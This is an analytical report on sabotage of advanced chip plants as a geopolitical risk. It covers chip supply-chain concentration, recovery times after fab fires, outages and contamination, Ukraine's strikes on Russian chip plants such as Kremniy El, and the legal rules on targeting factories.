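# Sabotage of advanced chip plants and their supply chains as a geopolitical risk

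## How advanced chips are made and what counts as sabotage

A fab is a factory that makes computer chips on discs of silicon. A foundry is a company that runs fabs to make chips other companies design. The largest foundry by far is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Its fabs, most of them in Taiwan, make nearly all the processors that train and run advanced AI systems. The memory chips used with those processors come mainly from South Korea. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, builds the machines that print the finest patterns on chips.

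Sabotage of a chip plant is deliberate damage or disruption meant to stop production. The risk is geopolitical because China claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force, and because governments now treat AI chips as a matter of national security. Attacks have already hit the wider chip industry. Ukraine has struck a chip plant in Russia, and Iranian strikes on Qatar's gas industry set off a helium shortage in 2026. The harm from an attack on the leading edge (the newest generations of chip manufacturing) would depend on how companies make such chips, how long the work takes and how many places can do it.

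### From design to server

Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI accelerators (chips built for training and running AI models), owns no fabs and pays other companies to make its processors. Its Blackwell generation still made up most of its system shipments in the quarter to July 2026, according to its quarterly filing (Nvidia, 2026), so a Blackwell accelerator is a reasonable example to follow through production.

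Nvidia sends out the chip's design as data, which specialists use to make masks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of the chip. The fab starts with a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon 300 millimetres across. Machines lay a thin film on it and then a light-sensitive coating, the resist. A lithography machine projects the mask's pattern onto the resist. Other machines etch away whatever the pattern has left bare, and fire charged atoms into the silicon to form transistors, the electronic switches that do the computing. Machines then remove the resist and repeat the cycle for the next layer.

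Modern chips can have up to 100 layers, according to ASML's *How microchips are made*, and every layer has to line up with the others to within nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). Ordinary light is too coarse to print the finest layers, so leading-edge fabs use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, on machines that only ASML makes.

The number of steps depends on what one counts as a step. ASML gives "hundreds" in that account and "thousands" in another, *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*. *Semiconductor Manufacturing Process*, a guide from the inspection software company Averroes, gives more than 1,000 for an advanced processor.

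After the last layer, the fab tests the wafer and a diamond saw cuts it into separate chips, or dies. A Blackwell die cannot yet be used for AI because it has almost no memory. It needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which memory makers build in their own fabs by stacking memory dies on top of one another. Advanced packaging joins the two. In TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), the processor and the HBM stacks sit side by side on a thin silicon layer full of very short wires. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections into the space, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* by the research institute Epoch AI. The finished package then goes to contract manufacturers, which assemble and test the final products. Nvidia uses Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet for this work, according to its *2026 Annual Report*.

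ASML gives the time from design to production as "up to four months" on one page and "more than three months" on the other. That can only sensibly mean the time in the fab, since designing a processor of this size takes years. Packaging and final testing take additional time. Silicon Forward's *The Semiconductor Chip Manufacturing Process* gives 24 to 28 weeks from the first step on the wafer to a chip ready to ship. Silicon Forward is an anonymous website that relies on a 2023 article, so its figure deserves little weight by itself, but about half a year is a reasonable working estimate.

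### Who makes what share of which chips

TSMC's share of about 70%, the number people quote most often, is a share of foundry revenue, though they often quote it as a share of the world's chips. TrendForce, a market research firm in Taipei, put TSMC at 69.9% of the foundry market in 2025, up from 64.4% the year before, as reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (2026). Focus Taiwan also reported TrendForce's figure for the second quarter of 2026, a record 72.5%. Counterpoint Research's *Global Semiconductor Foundry Market Share* puts TSMC at 73% for the first quarter, with Samsung's foundry arm second at 7%.

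These figures leave out chips that companies design and make for themselves, including most of Intel's processors and nearly all the world's memory. They also count what customers pay for manufacturing, which can be far less than the chips sell for. TSMC took in about $40 billion from all its customers between April and June 2026. Nvidia, one of those customers, reported revenue of $96 billion for a quarter that ended four weeks later. Revenue shares are also a poor guide to the number of chips made, because a wafer from the newest process costs many times as much as one from an old one.

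Not everything TSMC makes is advanced, either. In 2025 it earned 24% of its wafer revenue from its 3-nanometre process, 36% from 5-nanometre and 14% from 7-nanometre, according to TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2026). The remaining quarter came from older generations. (The nanometre labels are trade names for generations and no longer measure any part of the chip. Blackwell belongs to the 5-nanometre family.)

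TSMC's share is much higher than 70% at the leading edge. It has the "vast majority" of world capacity at 3 and 5 nanometres, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ* on its chip data. Claims that Taiwan makes 90% of the world's chips usually misstate an estimate that covers only the leading edge. TSMC does have rivals there. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometre products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC's own customers did. Those products were laptop and phone processors, though, and a rival with a working process would still need further development before it could make Nvidia's accelerators on it.

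A share of leading-edge chip production is a poor guide to a share of AI chip production. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used only about 12% of the advanced processor dies produced in 2025. The same four companies used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM. Most advanced dies went into phones, computers and other products that need neither.

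TSMC also does most of the packaging. Its CoWoS capacity grew from roughly 35,000 wafers a month in late 2024 to about 80,000 at the end of 2025, and Nvidia reportedly holds more than 60% of it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Why TSMC grew four times faster than its foundry rivals in 2025*. TSMC now makes some of its wafers in Arizona, but as of January 2026 those chips still had to be sent to Taiwan for packaging and testing, according to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*.

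HBM is the part of the chain where South Korea matters most. Nvidia's annual report lists three memory suppliers: SK Hynix and Samsung, which are Korean, and Micron, which is American. Epoch AI's *AI chip component cost shares* estimates that memory rose from 52% to 63% of the four big designers' spending on chip components between early 2024 and the end of 2025, while processor dies stayed at 13–14%. Memory also became the scarcest input during 2026, according to the newsletter techsoda in *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*.

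The treaty proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) depends on this concentration for enforcement. With so few producers, inspectors could track new AI chips from the factory onwards. But the concentration also makes a stoppage at any producer a problem for everyone.

### Why a fab is hard to replace or restart

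Replacing a lost fab takes years, however much money is available. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in January 2026 that a new fab takes two to three years to build, and that most of the $52–56 billion the company planned to invest that year would add no output before 2028. Moving production to a competitor is also slow. Each foundry's process has its own design rules, so the customer has to rework the chip, and Stratechery estimates that getting it working on a new process takes years. There is also little idle capacity to move to. TSMC's 3- and 5-nanometre lines were fully booked in the second quarter of 2026, and Nvidia more than doubled its commitments to suppliers in a single quarter, from $119 billion to $279 billion, to secure supply.

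Some parts of the chain can grow faster. TSMC more than doubled its CoWoS packaging capacity in about a year, but it had its own engineers, its usual suppliers and everything else in working order. A company rebuilding after an attack might have none of these.

Restarting a damaged fab is a different problem from building one, because a halt can spoil the wafers in process and put the tools out of adjustment. Fabs run day and night in clean air at a constant temperature, with tools aligned to nanometres. After a halt, engineers have to check and recalibrate the tools before the output is good enough to sell. The University of Illinois course text *Computer creation and supply chains* notes that chipmaking has a great many steps, each sensitive to detail. None is a great secret, but it is very hard to get them all right at once and at commercial scale.

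Because each wafer takes so long to process, the gap in supply also lasts longer than the halt. TSMC's annual report for 2025 puts the combined capacity of its four largest fab complexes at over 13 million wafers, evidently per year. If each wafer spends three months in the fab, about 3 million unfinished wafers are inside at any moment. If a halt ruined every wafer in a fab, the fab could restart the next morning and still ship nothing for three months. A power cut of minutes can therefore lose far more than minutes of output, though few halts ruin every wafer and actual recovery times vary a good deal.

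Inputs are the other constraint. A fab cannot quickly swap one supplier's silicon or chemicals for another's, because a slight impurity can ruin a batch. TSMC makes its silicon suppliers pass a strict certification before it buys from them, and three suppliers accounted for 55% of its procurement spending in 2025. To guard against disruption, it buys wafers from several sources. It says that most of its gas suppliers have plants in more than one region, and its *Risk Governance* statement refers to alternative suppliers and "strategic inventories". The company does not say how many weeks those inventories would last.

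### Four forms of sabotage

The same statement lists sabotage among the threats TSMC prepares for, along with earthquakes, gas leaks, cyberattacks and equipment failure, but does not define it. The definition above, deliberate damage or disruption meant to stop production, covers suppliers and utilities as well as fabs. In its filing with American regulators for 2023, *20F 2023FY* (2024), TSMC warns that damage to a supplier's plant or to one of its own fabs could cut its output.

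Sabotage takes four forms, which differ in how the attacker reaches the plant. Kinetic sabotage uses military weapons such as missiles, drones or bombs, usually from a distance and often with little attempt to hide who fired them. Cyber sabotage reaches the plant through its computers. TSMC says in its annual report that a serious cyberattack could shut its production lines until the company had dealt with it. In paramilitary sabotage, people sent or hired by a government or armed group do physical damage while out of uniform, for instance by setting a fire or cutting a cable. In insider sabotage, the attacker is an employee or contractor who already has permission to be in the plant. These forms can overlap. An employee who plants malicious software is both an insider and a cyber attacker, but it makes sense to class the case as insider sabotage because the plant's trust in its staff made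 the attack possible.

Accidents, espionage and export controls can all look like sabotage from outside. Accidents include earthquakes, and TSMC booked losses of about NT$3 billion from the one in April 2024 and NT$5.3 billion (roughly $160 million) from those in January 2025, after insurance. Espionage takes secrets but leaves the machines running. Export controls can cost more than either. When the American government began to require licences for Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, the company took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. The government imposed that restriction openly and by law, and it left production capacity unchanged.

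Real events are not always easy to classify. An intruder in a company's network may want to steal designs, extort money or stop production, and the victim may not know which until the intruder acts. Extortion that deliberately halts production is sabotage under this definition, even though the motive is money. Iran's strikes in Qatar are a harder case. They were deliberate attacks on gas plants, but the helium shortage they caused for chipmakers was a side effect unless the attackers meant to disrupt chipmaking.

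Intent is often the hardest thing to establish, and it is usually much harder to determine than how long production stopped. A fire set deliberately leaves much the same wreckage as one caused by an overheated cable, and it may destroy the evidence of its cause. Malicious software can spread to machines its creators never had in mind. A ship's crew may cut an undersea cable with the anchor through carelessness or on orders. Investigators who identify the person responsible still have to show who gave the instruction, and a government that worked through hired criminals will deny it. Victims' accounts may also be biased, since a company may prefer to report a technical fault. Many insurance policies exclude acts of war, so who pays for the damage can depend on how the incident is classified.

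A stoppage is a full or partial halt of production, whatever its cause. This report treats stoppages as geopolitically important if they last for weeks or more. At its mid-2026 sales rate, TSMC would lose or postpone about $3 billion of revenue in a week without output, which would hurt the company and its customers. But stocks of finished chips and overtime afterwards can make up for much of a short halt, and AI chips already installed in data centres keep working. After several weeks, the stocks run low and the supply of new chips starts to fall. The threshold applies to the length of the stoppage rather than the attack, so it includes a single strike that idles a plant for two months but excludes a year of break-ins that never stops a production line.

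## How long chip plants stay down after fires, earthquakes and contamination

Accidents provide the best public evidence on how long a chip plant takes to recover. A listed company that loses weeks of output to a fire has to explain the loss to its shareholders, usually with dates and figures, while the victim of an attack may prefer to keep quiet about the damage. Much of the repair work would be the same after an attack, because replacing a burnt machine takes just as long whether the fire was accidental or deliberate.

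### From a stoppage to lost output

A plant does not return to full output the day it restarts, so the length of the shutdown understates the loss. If output rises steadily from zero to its earlier level, it averages half that level during the climb. A plant that spends *Z* weeks at zero and *C* weeks climbing therefore loses *Z* + *C*/2 weeks of full production. For example, a plant that spends four weeks at zero and then climbs steadily for eight loses 4 + 8/2 = 8 weeks of production, although it takes twelve weeks to return to normal. In a partial halt, only the missing share counts, so a plant that runs at half output for two weeks loses one week of production. Ruined wafers add to the loss, so spoiling two weeks' worth of them adds two weeks.

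On 19 March 2021, a fire broke out at the Naka factory of Renesas, a Japanese company that makes many of the chips used in cars. It burned from 2:47 to 8:12 in the morning, according to Renesas' *Notice Regarding the Semiconductor Manufacturing Factory (Naka Factory) Fire* (2021). The fire affected only part of the work in one building, but it stopped that building's whole production line for 300-millimetre wafers. Renesas first had to get the clean room working again. During the repairs, the company reported that as many as 1,600 people a day came to help from equipment makers, materials suppliers, construction companies and other partners (Renesas, 2021).

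The line restarted on 17 April, 29 days after the fire. Renesas' *UPDATE 9* (2021) reports that the last replacement machine arrived on 27 May and that capacity was back to 88% of its pre-fire level by the end of that month. Capacity reached 100% on 24 June, 97 days after the fire, according to *UPDATE 10* (2021). These dates were close to the company's forecasts. It had aimed to restart within a month, and in late March its chief executive, Hidetoshi Shibata, said that normal production could take at least 100 days, according to AutoTechInsight's *Renesas could take about 100 days to reach normal production*.

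By the simple formula, 29 days at zero output and a 68-day climb amount to 63 lost days of production. That is too high, because the line had already reached 88% with 24 days to go. If output rose steadily to 88% and then steadily at a slower rate to 100%, the loss was about 55 days, not counting any ruined wafers. The final 24 days account for less than two of those lost days. Counting all the days to full recovery can therefore overstate the loss from a stoppage, while counting only the days to restart can understate it.

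### Lost wafers and lost machines

The mildest accidents spoil wafers but leave the plant able to work. On 19 January 2019 TSMC discovered that a bad batch of light-sensitive resist had contaminated wafers at one of its Taiwanese fabs. The company traced the fault to a chemical supplier after the wafers' yield (the share of chips that work) deviated from normal. TechPowerUp's *TSMC Revises Financial Outlook, Accounts for January Chemical Contamination and Lost Silicon* (2019) noted press reports of 10,000 to 30,000 affected wafers.

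The company's statement, TSMC (2019), describes scrapped wafers rather than a shutdown. TSMC expected the incident to reduce first-quarter revenue by about $550 million and to recover about the same amount in the second quarter, once the fab had made replacements. It eventually booked a loss of NT$3.4 billion (roughly $110 million), somewhat more than a malware outbreak had cost it the year before. Most of the $550 million was therefore delayed revenue. But TSMC could catch up within a quarter only because it had spare capacity. Its most advanced lines were fully booked in mid-2026, so a similar loss there would take longer to make up or would displace other customers' orders.

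Taiwan's recent earthquakes did similar damage. After the magnitude 6.4 earthquake of 21 January 2025 and its aftershocks, TSMC (2025) reported no structural damage to its fabs and normal water and power supplies, but it had to scrap some wafers in process. Normal production resumed within a few days, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Expects Q1 Revenue at Lower End of Guidance due to Earthquake* (2025). The $161 million loss was under 1% of the revenue TSMC expected for the quarter, based on figures in Reuters' *TSMC sees Q1 revenue near lower end of guidance on January earthquake* (2025). The April 2024 earthquake cost a little over half as much. TSMC's annual report also mentions damage to machinery and plant facilities in these earthquakes, but it was evidently light enough to repair without a long halt.

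Contamination at two Japanese factories in 2022 had a larger effect. Kioxia and Western Digital jointly run plants at Yokkaichi and Kitakami that make flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off. In late January, contaminated material partially disrupted production at both, according to Evertiq's *Kioxia's production returns to normal after contamination* (2022). Sources disagree on how long the plants were closed. Armstrong, writing for TechTarget, gives two weeks, while Tom's Hardware's *Almost a Month Later Contaminated WD, Kioxia NAND Fabs Resume Operations* gives almost a month. Western Digital (2022) announced in early March that the plants had returned to "normal operations" in late February, though they were still working back to full output. The company put its lost supply at about 7 exabytes (7 million terabytes) and expected most of the shortfall to fall between January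 and June.

Those 7 exabytes were 29% of what Western Digital had produced in a recent quarter, or nearly four weeks of its output, according to Blocks and Files' *Chemical contamination at Kioxia, Western Digital NAND fabs cleaned up*. The plants could have lost that much by closing for two weeks and then recovering steadily over four, or by closing for almost a month and recovering quickly, so the loss does not establish how long they were closed. The financial cost is also unclear. Western Digital excluded $250–270 million of charges from its adjusted profit margin for the quarter, but that sum included employee share awards and other items, so it is only an upper limit on the contamination charges in it.

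Samsung's plant in Austin, Texas, lost power during cold weather in February 2021. It stopped at 4 p.m. on 16 February, the first time the company had completely halted a chip plant, according to Asia Business Daily. The local utility expected to cut the supply for three days. The plant stayed shut for about four weeks, according to ChannelNews' *Texas Power and Water Outages Cost Samsung Over $347 Million*, even though Samsung had enough warning of the cut to prepare. Production passed 90% of its normal level on 31 March and was back to normal by the company's earnings call at the end of April, according to Asia Business Daily.

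The Korea Times (2021) reported that Samsung counted about 71,000 affected wafers and put the damage at 300–400 billion won (up to $360 million). Asia Business Daily had warned in February that losses could exceed a trillion won if the shutdown lasted more than ten days. That estimate proved far too high, even though the shutdown lasted nearly three times as long. The loss per affected wafer was roughly $4,000 to $5,000, and would be far higher for leading-edge wafers.

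The estimates below use the lost-output calculation for the three longer stoppages. The Samsung and Renesas figures exclude wafers ruined when the stoppages began, while the Western Digital figure includes all of the company's reported loss of supply.

| Stoppage | Time shut | Time until full output | Full production lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Digital and Kioxia, 2022 | Two weeks to almost a month | Up to five months | Nearly 4 weeks (Western Digital's share) |
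| Samsung Austin, 2021 | About 4 weeks | At most 10 weeks | 5–6 weeks |
| Renesas Naka, 2021 | 29 days | 97 days | About 8 weeks |

Whether a plant is down for days or months depends mainly on whether it has lost wafers or machines. A fab can replace scrapped wafers itself, as fast as its normal process and spare capacity allow, but it has to get machines from outside suppliers. After the Naka fire, Renesas had to wait for these deliveries, and each machine then needed several weeks of installation and adjustment before it could be used. The last one arrived ten weeks after the fire. Because a wafer has to go through every stage of the process, a few missing machines can hold back a line in which everything else works.

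Samsung's shutdown only partly fits this division. The company reported no large-scale loss of machines, yet its plant was shut for almost as long as Renesas's Naka plant. Recalibrating a whole plant's tools is a lot of work even when there has been no fire. Samsung recovered faster after restarting, with output passing 90% in about two weeks, while Renesas was still at 88% after more than six weeks.

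Early estimates also tend to overstate how long machines will be down and understate how much material is spoiled. Samsung said it had returned to normal sooner than it expected, and Renesas recovered slightly ahead of its chief executive's forecast. But TSMC scrapped more wafers in 2019 than it first planned, and Western Digital raised its loss from "at least 6.5" exabytes in its first notice (Western Digital, 2022) to about 7. Engineers can see which machines have burned, but it takes longer to find out which wafers are still good. Four or five cases are too few to make this a rule.

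### The explosion at Kiryat Gat

The most recent serious accident happened on 14 October 2026 at Intel's Fab 28 in Kiryat Gat, southern Israel. An explosion and fire during a gas delivery killed two workers and seriously injured a third. The plant makes laptop and server processors using technology that Intel once called 10-nanometre, a few generations behind the leading edge.

There was no apparent suspicion of a hostile act in the explosion at Intel's Kiryat Gat plant, according to The Times of Israel's *Second worker dies of wounds sustained in Intel plant blast* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Two killed, one seriously hurt in explosion at Intel’s chip plant* reported that the police commander at the scene said he could not, at that moment, point to any suspicion of crime or negligence. An attack was an obvious possibility because Intel had feared during the war that a missile from Iran or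 Gaza might hit the plant, according to Globes' *Kiryat Gat explosion proves costly for Intel* (2026), and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu was visiting the city when the explosion happened.

By the following day the police had ruled out sabotage and crime and were focusing on a technical failure, according to Globes (2026). They were still taking statements from employees and collecting footage from the plant's cameras. They shared the investigation with the labour and environment ministries, while Intel's safety staff ran their own. Ynet reported the fire service's preliminary finding that part of a gas container had failed.

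To separate an accident from sabotage, investigators usually look for the place where the failure began and ask whether an equipment fault can explain the damage. They then check that explanation against witness accounts, camera footage and records of who had access. Kiryat Gat was a fairly easy case because the explosion happened during a known delivery, with workers present. But investigators also have to establish why a part broke, and the fire service could not yet tell whether this one had simply worn out or whether someone could have prevented the failure. The police ruled out sabotage after one day, which is good evidence that they had found no sign of it, but they did so before anyone had fully explained the accident.

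On 19 October employees at the same plant had to shelter indoors because of a suspected leak of hazardous material. Ynet reported that the cause was not yet known. Nothing in the reporting tied this incident, the second in a week, to an attacker, and one accident can leave a site more prone to another.

Contamination is harder for outsiders to judge because there is no fire and often no public emergency, and the company may be the only source on what happened. In 2019, TSMC named the material at fault and described the problem. Western Digital never said which chemical was contaminated, according to Blocks and Files, so the public has little way to check the cause.

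The effect on production at Kiryat Gat became clear only when Intel reported its quarterly results on 29 October. The fab was shut the day after the explosion, although Globes reported that most activity at the site looked normal from outside, except in the area where the gas containers stood. *Deadly Intel Fab 28 explosion causes two-week shutdown, to cost $600 million*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, told investors the fab had been down "for about two weeks". He expected production to restart by 1 November but did not guarantee it.

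Intel estimated that the shutdown would reduce its revenue by about $300 million in the fourth quarter and by a similar amount in the first quarter of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Intel shares drop 21% on Israel factory blast, PC weakness*. The fourth-quarter loss is about 2% of the $15–16 billion Intel forecast for that quarter. The loss spreads over two quarters because wafers take months to become finished chips. Intel's engineers were still working out which wafers in the line they could use, and Zinsner did not rule out a further impact. Intel has not said how long the fab will take to return to full output. If it restarted on 1 November and climbed steadily to full output over four weeks, it would lose about four and a half weeks of production, plus the ruined wafers.

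Intel's shares fell by 21% after the announcement, which would remove more than $80 billion of market value. The company had also warned of weak demand for personal computers lasting into 2027, so the fall can't be used to measure the damage at Kiryat Gat. Globes called the damage at the plant the worst documented in the history of any Intel factory. If that is right, Intel has operated for more than half a century without a publicly known fab outage much longer than two weeks.

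### What the accidents leave untested

None of these events destroyed a whole leading-edge fab. The fire at Naka did the most physical damage, but only to part of one building at a company that mostly makes older kinds of chips. Samsung's plant stopped completely but was largely undamaged. Earthquakes did hit TSMC, which makes the most advanced chips, but its fabs suffered no structural damage in 2025 and were working normally within days.

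Renesas needed about three months to recover from the loss of some of its machines, and TSMC needs two to three years to build a new fab. A badly damaged leading-edge fab would take somewhere between the two to recover, or longer than a new fab if workers first had to clear the ruins. The accidents give little basis for a more precise estimate. Recovery time would depend heavily on which machines survived. Renesas could get its replacements in ten weeks, but a fab that lost several EUV machines would have to wait for ASML, which already has other customers waiting.

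Renesas also made its repairs under very favourable conditions. Its suppliers were undamaged, the country was at peace, and partners could send well over a thousand people a day to a single site. Damage to several plants at once would leave fewer specialists and spare machines for each. The Texas power cuts were a mild example. King (2021) reported in *Texas power failures shut down chip factories* that they also shut two plants belonging to NXP, a major supplier of chips to carmakers, but those plants needed little more than power, water and time to recover. After an attack, repair crews might have to work at a plant that the attacker could hit again, and equipment makers might refuse to send staff or replace expensive machines until the danger had passed.

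## Ukraine's strikes on the Kremniy El chip plant in Russia

Ukraine struck Kremniy El, a chip plant in the Russian city of Bryansk, at least seven times between August 2023 and July 2026, so repair crews have had to work at a site under repeated attack. Ukraine used drones until 2025 and cruise missiles in March 2026. The plant twice announced that it had stopped work. Almost all other information about the damage comes from Russian and Ukrainian officials or from Ukrainian media, so it matters who made each claim.

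### What the plant makes and for whom

Kremniy El makes integrated circuits, diodes, transistors and power modules, according to UNN's *In Russia, the "Kremniy El Group" plant*. Many of these are simple parts that switch electric current or control its direction. The plant employed 1,700 people and produced about 3.9 billion roubles' worth of goods a year, according to The Moscow Times' *Major Russian Microchip Factory Halts Production After Ukrainian Drone Strikes* (2025). That is roughly $40 million, which TSMC takes in as revenue in a little over two hours.

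Nearly all of Kremniy El's output goes to the military. Local media reports cited by The Moscow Times put the Russian Defence Ministry's share at 94%, while Khomenko's *Drone Strike Hits One of Russia's Largest Microelectronics Plant in Bryansk* gives about 90%. The parts go into weapons including Pantsir air-defence systems and Iskander missiles. The plant's director, Oleg Dantsev, has called it Russia's second-largest microelectronics producer and the only supplier of components for many military products, according to Frontliner's *Armed Forces of Ukraine strike Kremniy EL plant in Bryansk*. If he is right, the plant matters more than its sales suggest, because Russia cannot simply order those parts elsewhere.

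Ukraine's Defence Ministry calls the plant "a legitimate target" and says it wants to weaken Russia's ability to hit Ukrainian cities with missiles, according to ArmyInform's *‘This Is a Legitimate Target’* (2026).

### Drone strikes from 2023 to 2025

Drones first hit the plant around the end of August 2023 and returned just over a week later. After the September strike, the regional governor, Alexander Bogomaz, reported a brief fire in an "administrative building" at an industrial site and no casualties, according to The Moscow Times' *Drones Target Russian Microchip Plant* (2023). Russia's Defence Ministry said it had intercepted two drones. An anonymous local news channel published a photograph that it said showed smoke coming from Kremniy El. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet, later claimed in *Ukraine Strikes the “Brain” of Russian Missiles, Destroying Key Microchip Plant*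 that the 2023 strikes had completely disrupted the plant's work. It offers no evidence, and a brief office fire is unlikely to have had that effect.

The strike of 19 October 2024 did far more damage. The Kyiv Independent's *Russian electronics plant reportedly on fire after drone strike in Bryansk* reports that Bogomaz again mentioned only "non-residential" buildings and mentioned no casualties, and that the Defence Ministry said 17 drones were shot down over the region. Ukrainian authorities had not yet commented. Two days later the plant announced that it had stopped production. It had evacuated 300 employees, according to UNN's *One of the largest military microelectronics plants in Russia suspends operations* (2024). Dantsev said the plant was struggling to buy spare parts for its production equipment and power systems, according to Ukrinform's *Defense microelectronics plant in Bryansk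 halts production following drone attack*.

The plant's statement deserves more weight than the governor's because the plant admitted damage that he had left out, although a supplier that is late with its defence orders may have reasons to publicise an attack. The plant gave no restart date, but it must have resumed at least some work within 14 weeks, since it announced another suspension on 24 January 2025.

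In January the plant's press service told the state news agency TASS that six drones had damaged part of the production facilities and a warehouse of finished goods, without casualties. The Defence Ministry said only that it had shot down 37 drones over the region that night. A Ukrainian official, Andriy Kovalenko, also reported that the plant had suspended work, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Kremniy plant in Bryansk, Russia, suspends work after drone strikes* (2025). This is the best-supported stoppage of the campaign because both the plant and Kovalenko reported it, though neither said how long it lasted.

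Drones targeted the plant again on 28 April 2025. According to Hromadske's *Drones target Bryansk’s Kremniy EL factory, key Russian arms supplier* (2025), Bogomaz reported one death and one injury in the region, and ASTRA, an independent Russian news channel, reported direct hits on the plant. Kovalenko confirmed the attack. None of these sources reported a halt in production.

### The missile strike of March 2026

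On the evening of 10 March 2026 Ukraine hit the plant with British-French Storm Shadow cruise missiles. This time Ukraine claimed the strike openly. The Defence Ministry said the missiles had damaged production facilities, and President Volodymyr Zelensky congratulated the armed forces, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe. ASTRA used eyewitness footage to confirm, independently of either government, that the plant was the site of the attack.

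Bogomaz called the strike an "inhumane act" and at first reported six people killed and 42 injured. He later raised the toll to seven killed, including one plant employee, and 47 wounded, according to Frontliner. Bulin noted in *The Defense Forces attacked the “Kremniy El” plant* that Russian Telegram channels described the casualties as workers. Local residents quoted by Frontliner claimed that between 17 and 200 plant workers had died, a range too wide for the figures to be treated as more than rumour.

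Frontliner suspects a cover-up and says the missiles arrived during a shift change, when many workers were on site. A strike at that time seems unlikely to have killed only one employee unless most of the others had reached shelter, but nobody has independently verified a higher death toll.

Ukrainian accounts of the damage also differ. UNITED24 Media reported that seven missiles had destroyed the central building and "completely wiped out" production. It argued that rebuilding could take years because sanctions have cut the plant off from the American and Japanese technology it used. Frontliner wrote more cautiously that capacity had fallen significantly.

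### Evidence on recovery and weapons output

The only reports from inside the plant after the March strike come from ATESH, a pro-Ukrainian partisan movement. Its agents said production had stopped and crews were doing emergency repairs. Two Ukrainian news agencies headlined ATESH's account differently. Ukrinform's *Russian plant 'Kremniy El' still not resumed production after strike* emphasized the halt, while UNN's *After the strike on "Kremniy El" in Bryansk* focused on the rush to restart.

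On 7 July 2026 Ukraine's General Staff reported another hit on Kremniy El and said it was still assessing the damage, according to УНН's *Генштаб* (2026). The plant may have been producing again, which would mean it had partly recovered in under 17 weeks. Or Ukraine may have wanted to stop the repairs before production resumed. Either way, the July strike makes it less likely that UNITED24 Media was right to claim the March strike had put the plant permanently out of operation.

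There is no public evidence that Russia made fewer weapons because of these strikes. UNITED24 Media predicted that the loss of the plant would halt production of Iskanders and of the Izdeliye-30, a new cruise missile. Testing that prediction would require reliable counts of the missiles Russia built before and after March 2026, which neither government has published.

A shortage of parts might also take months to show. Missile factories can use any components they have in stock, and smuggled chips may replace some Russian ones. The Izdeliye-30 already contains parts from the United States, China, Taiwan and several European countries, according to Ukrainian military intelligence figures in Frontliner. Because Ukraine has hit many other Russian arms factories, a fall in missile output would be hard to attribute to the damage at Kremniy El.

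### Strikes on other Russian chip plants

In May 2025 Ukraine widened the campaign to other chip plants. Ten drones reached a semiconductor plant in Bolkhov, in the Oryol region, according to a Ukrainian military statement quoted in Evertiq's *Ukrainian drone strike targets Russian semiconductor plant* (2025). The regional governor confirmed damage and reported no casualties. A week later a drone damaged the roof and part of a building at Mikron, Russia's largest chipmaker, in Zelenograd near Moscow, according to ASTRA's account in Charter97's *The AFU Hit Russia's Largest Microelectronics Production Facility* (2025). In May 2026 drones attacked Zelenograd again, and Ukraine's General Staff said they had hit the Angstrem chip plant, according to Euromaidan Press' *War is returning to where it came from*.

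The strike on the Voronezh Semiconductor Device Plant on 22 June 2026 was much deadlier. Ukraine said it had fired cruise missiles at a maker of missile components. Governor Alexander Gusev confirmed at least five deaths and severe damage to a "production facility", which he did not name. The Moscow Times' *Ukraine Strikes Electronics Plant in Voronezh, Killing At Least 5* (2026) identified the plant from images. Gusev said most employees had reached the shelter in time. The toll later rose to six killed and 68 injured, according to Фокус's *Атеш" знеструмив завод комплектуючих для "Іскандер-К*. The article also cites an unnamed source who claimed that the missiles had almost completely destroyed three production floors.

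In September ATESH claimed that one of its agents had sabotaged the Voronezh plant, leaving it without full power for several weeks and delaying missile production. ATESH said it had held back the news to protect the agent. UNN's *"ATESH" reported sabotage at a plant* (2026) noted that no independent source had confirmed the damage or the delays. If the sabotage came after the June strike, ATESH's claim fits poorly with the unnamed source's claim that three production floors were ruined, because a plant that badly damaged would have had few deliveries left to delay.

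Ukraine has also hit the Voskhod chip plant in Kaluga, but nobody has independently confirmed the extent of the damage. Centrum.cz's *Rusko chtělo Ukrajinu zimou položit na kolena* argues that losing one such supplier will not stop Russia's missile attacks, though it may later slow the replacement of used missiles. On 23 October 2026, missiles hit the Proton plant in Oryol, which makes diodes, transistors and other components. Local channels reported at least four Ukrainian-made Flamingo missiles, while a pro-war Russian channel blamed Storm Shadows, according to The Moscow Times' *Украина ударила по одному из крупнейших российских заводов оптоэлектроники в Орле* (2026). No damage or casualty figures were available yet.

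### When a factory is a lawful target

The main rules on targeting are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that binds both Russia and Ukraine. Under Article 52, a factory is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. A factory that does not meet both conditions is a civilian object, which neither side may attack.

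An attack on a military objective can still be unlawful. The rule of proportionality in Article 51 prohibits an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause harm to civilians and civilian objects that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Article 57 also requires precautions, such as checking the target and choosing weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm. Lawyers apply these rules to what the commander knew or should have known before the attack, so a high death toll does not by itself prove a violation.

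Kremniy El fairly clearly qualifies as a military objective if the reports about its customers are even roughly right. It makes parts for missiles and air-defence systems, and the Russian military takes nearly all of them. Ukraine does not have to prove that missile output later fell, because the legal test is the advantage an attacker could reasonably expect. But each new strike needs its own justification. If the March missile strike had ended production, Ukraine would have needed another reason to hit the site in July, such as preventing repairs.

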